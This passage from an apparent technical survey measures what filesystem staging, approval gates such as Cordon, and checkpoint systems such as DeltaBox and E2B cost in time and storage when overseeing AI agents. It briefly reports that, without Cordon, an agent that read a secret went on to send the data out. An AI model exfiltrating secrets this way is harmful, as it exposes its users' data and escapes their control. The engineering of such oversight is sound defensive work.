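Staging can slow down every read and write, and these delays occur while the agent's commands run, so they don't overlap with the wait for the model's reply. Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS, OverlayFS and BranchFS, a research filesystem that runs outside the Linux kernel, by reading and writing a 1 GB file that was already staged. They compared each with Ext4, the ordinary Linux filesystem underneath.

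| Operation | Ext4 | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential read from disk | 0.5 GB/s | 0% | +1% | −3% |
| Sequential read from memory | 2.5 GB/s | +1% | −23% | −62% |
| Sequential write | 0.9 GB/s | −2% | −15% | −85% |
| Random read from disk | 0.03 GB/s | −2% | 0% | −17% |
| Random read from memory | 2.3 GB/s | 0% | −19% | −93% |
| Random write | 0.8 GB/s | −1% | −12% | −84% |

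When data comes from disk, the disk is usually so slow that the filesystem hardly affects speed. The filesystems differ noticeably when Linux already has the data in memory, which is common for an agent that keeps reading the same project. The table leaves out the first write to an existing file, when YoloFS has to copy the file. For the shop's 2 GB photos.zip, just reading the original from this disk would take at least four seconds.

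In a longer test, the researchers set up a copy of the Linux kernel's source code, built it, and rebuilt it after each of a series of changes. YoloFS was as fast as Ext4 until the final commit, which took an extra 3.5 seconds for more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower overall. BranchFS added over two minutes to a 20-second build and then failed because of a bug. A YoloFS commit also takes longer the more snapshots the session contains, but the delay would hardly be noticeable for the tea task's single changed file.

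How long a diff takes depends on how the monitor finds the changes. To hash every file in a 10 GB project, the monitor must read all 10 GB, which takes at least 20 seconds at 0.5 GB/s and much longer if the files are small and scattered. A journal like YoloFS's lists the changed paths, so the monitor only has to read those files. Evaluating φ on the result is quick for a rule like the tea rule, but if φ requires a test suite to pass, the tests may take longer than everything else the monitor does.

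### Why rejected tasks finish sooner

Chen and colleagues measured what Cordon adds to a whole task by running their 45 risky workflows without it and then with three ways of answering its approval requests. The times include the wait for an answer. The model calls and tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) are totals for all 45 workflows.

| Set-up | Mean task time | Model calls | Tokens |
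|---|---|---|---|
| Without Cordon | 25.55 s | 162 | 1.89 million |
| Cordon, everything approved | 31.35 s | 119 | 1.36 million |
| Cordon, risky work rejected | 23.64 s | 125 | 1.42 million |
| Cordon, some of each | 31.12 s | 127 | 1.45 million |

Tasks finished 7.5% sooner when Cordon rejected risky work, because the agent stopped before most of the steps it would otherwise have taken. Without Cordon, an agent that had read a secret went on to build a command, send the data and consider the result. Harmless tasks have no such steps to cut, so Cordon's extra work only slows them down.

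Cordon's own processing took 22–23% of the running time, excluding the wait for approval. A harmless task with the same mix of work would take roughly 30% longer with Cordon. The increase could be greater in a large project, because Cordon copies the working directory before running a command. Chen and colleagues also tested ordinary tasks, but they compared success rates there, not running times.

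The approval times are also optimistic. Excluding the wait for approval, tasks took about 19 seconds with Cordon, 24.6–27.9% less than without it. Including the wait, they averaged 31.35 seconds, so each approval took only about 12 seconds, which leaves little time to read a diff.

Cordon rolls back faster than Git but takes longer overall, because it does more work before anything goes wrong. It discarded staged changes in a median of 4.17 ms, while the Git commands took 11 to 22 ms to repair the real files. The complete sequence of a bad step, a rollback and a check took 179 ms with Cordon and about 100 to 111 ms with Git. The extra time is reasonable for the agent's user, since Git left the files in the wrong state in most of those trials.

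### A budget for 200 steps

These measurements can't be combined into a single ranking. Each group tested its own system, on tasks ranging from kernel builds to customer support. Zhong and colleagues used a 16-core server with a SATA disk, while Dong and colleagues used a 96-core server with a faster NVMe disk. Guo and colleagues ran Planarian on ZFS but took full snapshots on an ordinary filesystem, so some of Planarian's advantage comes from ZFS. An independent comparison using DAPLab's StateFork interface would be fairer.

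A rough budget is safest when the figures for both mechanisms come from the same experiment, so this one assumes that E2B and DeltaBox perform as they did in Dong and colleagues' test. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps of ten seconds each, eight for the model's reply and two for the command. The monitor takes a checkpoint after every step, rolls back ten times, and spends five seconds at the end on the diff, the check and the commit.

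| Part | With E2B | With DeltaBox |
|---|---|---|
| Model replies and commands | 2,000 s | 2,000 s |
| 200 checkpoints | 214.4 s | 0 s (2.2 s of hidden work) |
| Ten restores | 4.2 s | 0.02 s |
| Diff, check and commit | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | 2,224 s (37 minutes) | 2,005 s (33 minutes) |
| Total with one ten-minute approval | 2,824 s (47 minutes) | 2,605 s (43 minutes) |

E2B's checkpoints and restores take 10% of this session, compared with 41.5% of the published searches. Dong and colleagues' figures imply that the model and the commands together took only about two seconds per round in those searches, and the agent restored an earlier state after almost every round. Fast checkpoints and restores are therefore most valuable for searches and training, where a system restores the same state many times. In an ordinary session, a harness outside the virtual machine could probably take E2B's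 checkpoints during the model's eight-second replies, which would eliminate most of the 214 seconds.

The approval takes longer than either mechanism. A ten-minute approval lasts as long as 560 E2B checkpoints, so how often an agent waits for a person affects the total time more than the choice of checkpointing system. If the manager took 13.5 hours, the median wait for code reviews at the end of Yu and colleagues' study, the difference between the two mechanisms would be less than half a percent of the total time.

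The agent can work on something else during the wait, but the staged changes have to stay in storage. DeltaBox could free memory by discarding its frozen processes and keeping their images on disk. If the manager then rejected the diff and sent the agent back to an earlier step, the restore would take about seven milliseconds longer.

### How much storage to plan for

The changes per step also give an estimate of storage. Let F be the size of the files, M the size of the process memory and n the number of steps. With the average changes from Dong and colleagues' searches, a session that starts with one full copy needs

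storage = F + M + n × (0.00005 × F + 0.122 × M)

Suppose the shop has 10 GB of files and the agent's processes use 1 GB of memory. Each step then adds 0.5 MB of file changes and 122 MB of memory changes. The table compares one 200-step session with a month of daily sessions, assuming the sessions share the original files.

| What the shop keeps | One session | 30 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| A full copy after every step | 2,200 GB | 66,000 GB |
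| Changes to files and memory | 35.5 GB | 775 GB |
| Changes to files only | 10.1 GB | 13 GB |

Memory images account for nearly all the growth in storage. The shop needs them only to resume a session from an earlier step, so it can delete them soon after the commit. File changes are small enough to keep for months, which helps when harm goes unnoticed at first. A year of file changes from 365 sessions would need about 47 GB.

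The estimate depends heavily on the task. An agent that installs packages or builds a large program can write gigabytes in one step, while the tea task changes only 40 prices and one line. Small edits also write more data to disk than the size of the edit. When Dong and colleagues replayed edits to files of up to 8 KB, each edit wrote an average of 136 KB on Ext4 and 27 KB on XFS, another Linux filesystem, with block sharing switched on.

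Measured snapshots vary widely in size and speed because they cover different things. *DART* (2026) saves only the structured data that an agent's tools work with, such as the fields of a scheduling form. Its largest snapshots were 12 to 15 KB and took tens of milliseconds to create. *RippleCP* (2026) archives a coding agent's workspace and conversation, but not its running processes. The compressed archives averaged 13.94 MB, and they took 4.38 seconds to create and 9.69 seconds to restore. Saving one after each of 200 steps would take 2.8 GB, even for these small projects.

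Deleting snapshots by age alone can break newer ones. If a snapshot contains only the changes since the previous one, restoring it requires the whole chain back to the last full copy. DeltaBox therefore keeps an old image as long as any checkpoint the agent could still return to depends on it. To delete everything older than a month, an operator can first merge the old changes into a new full copy.
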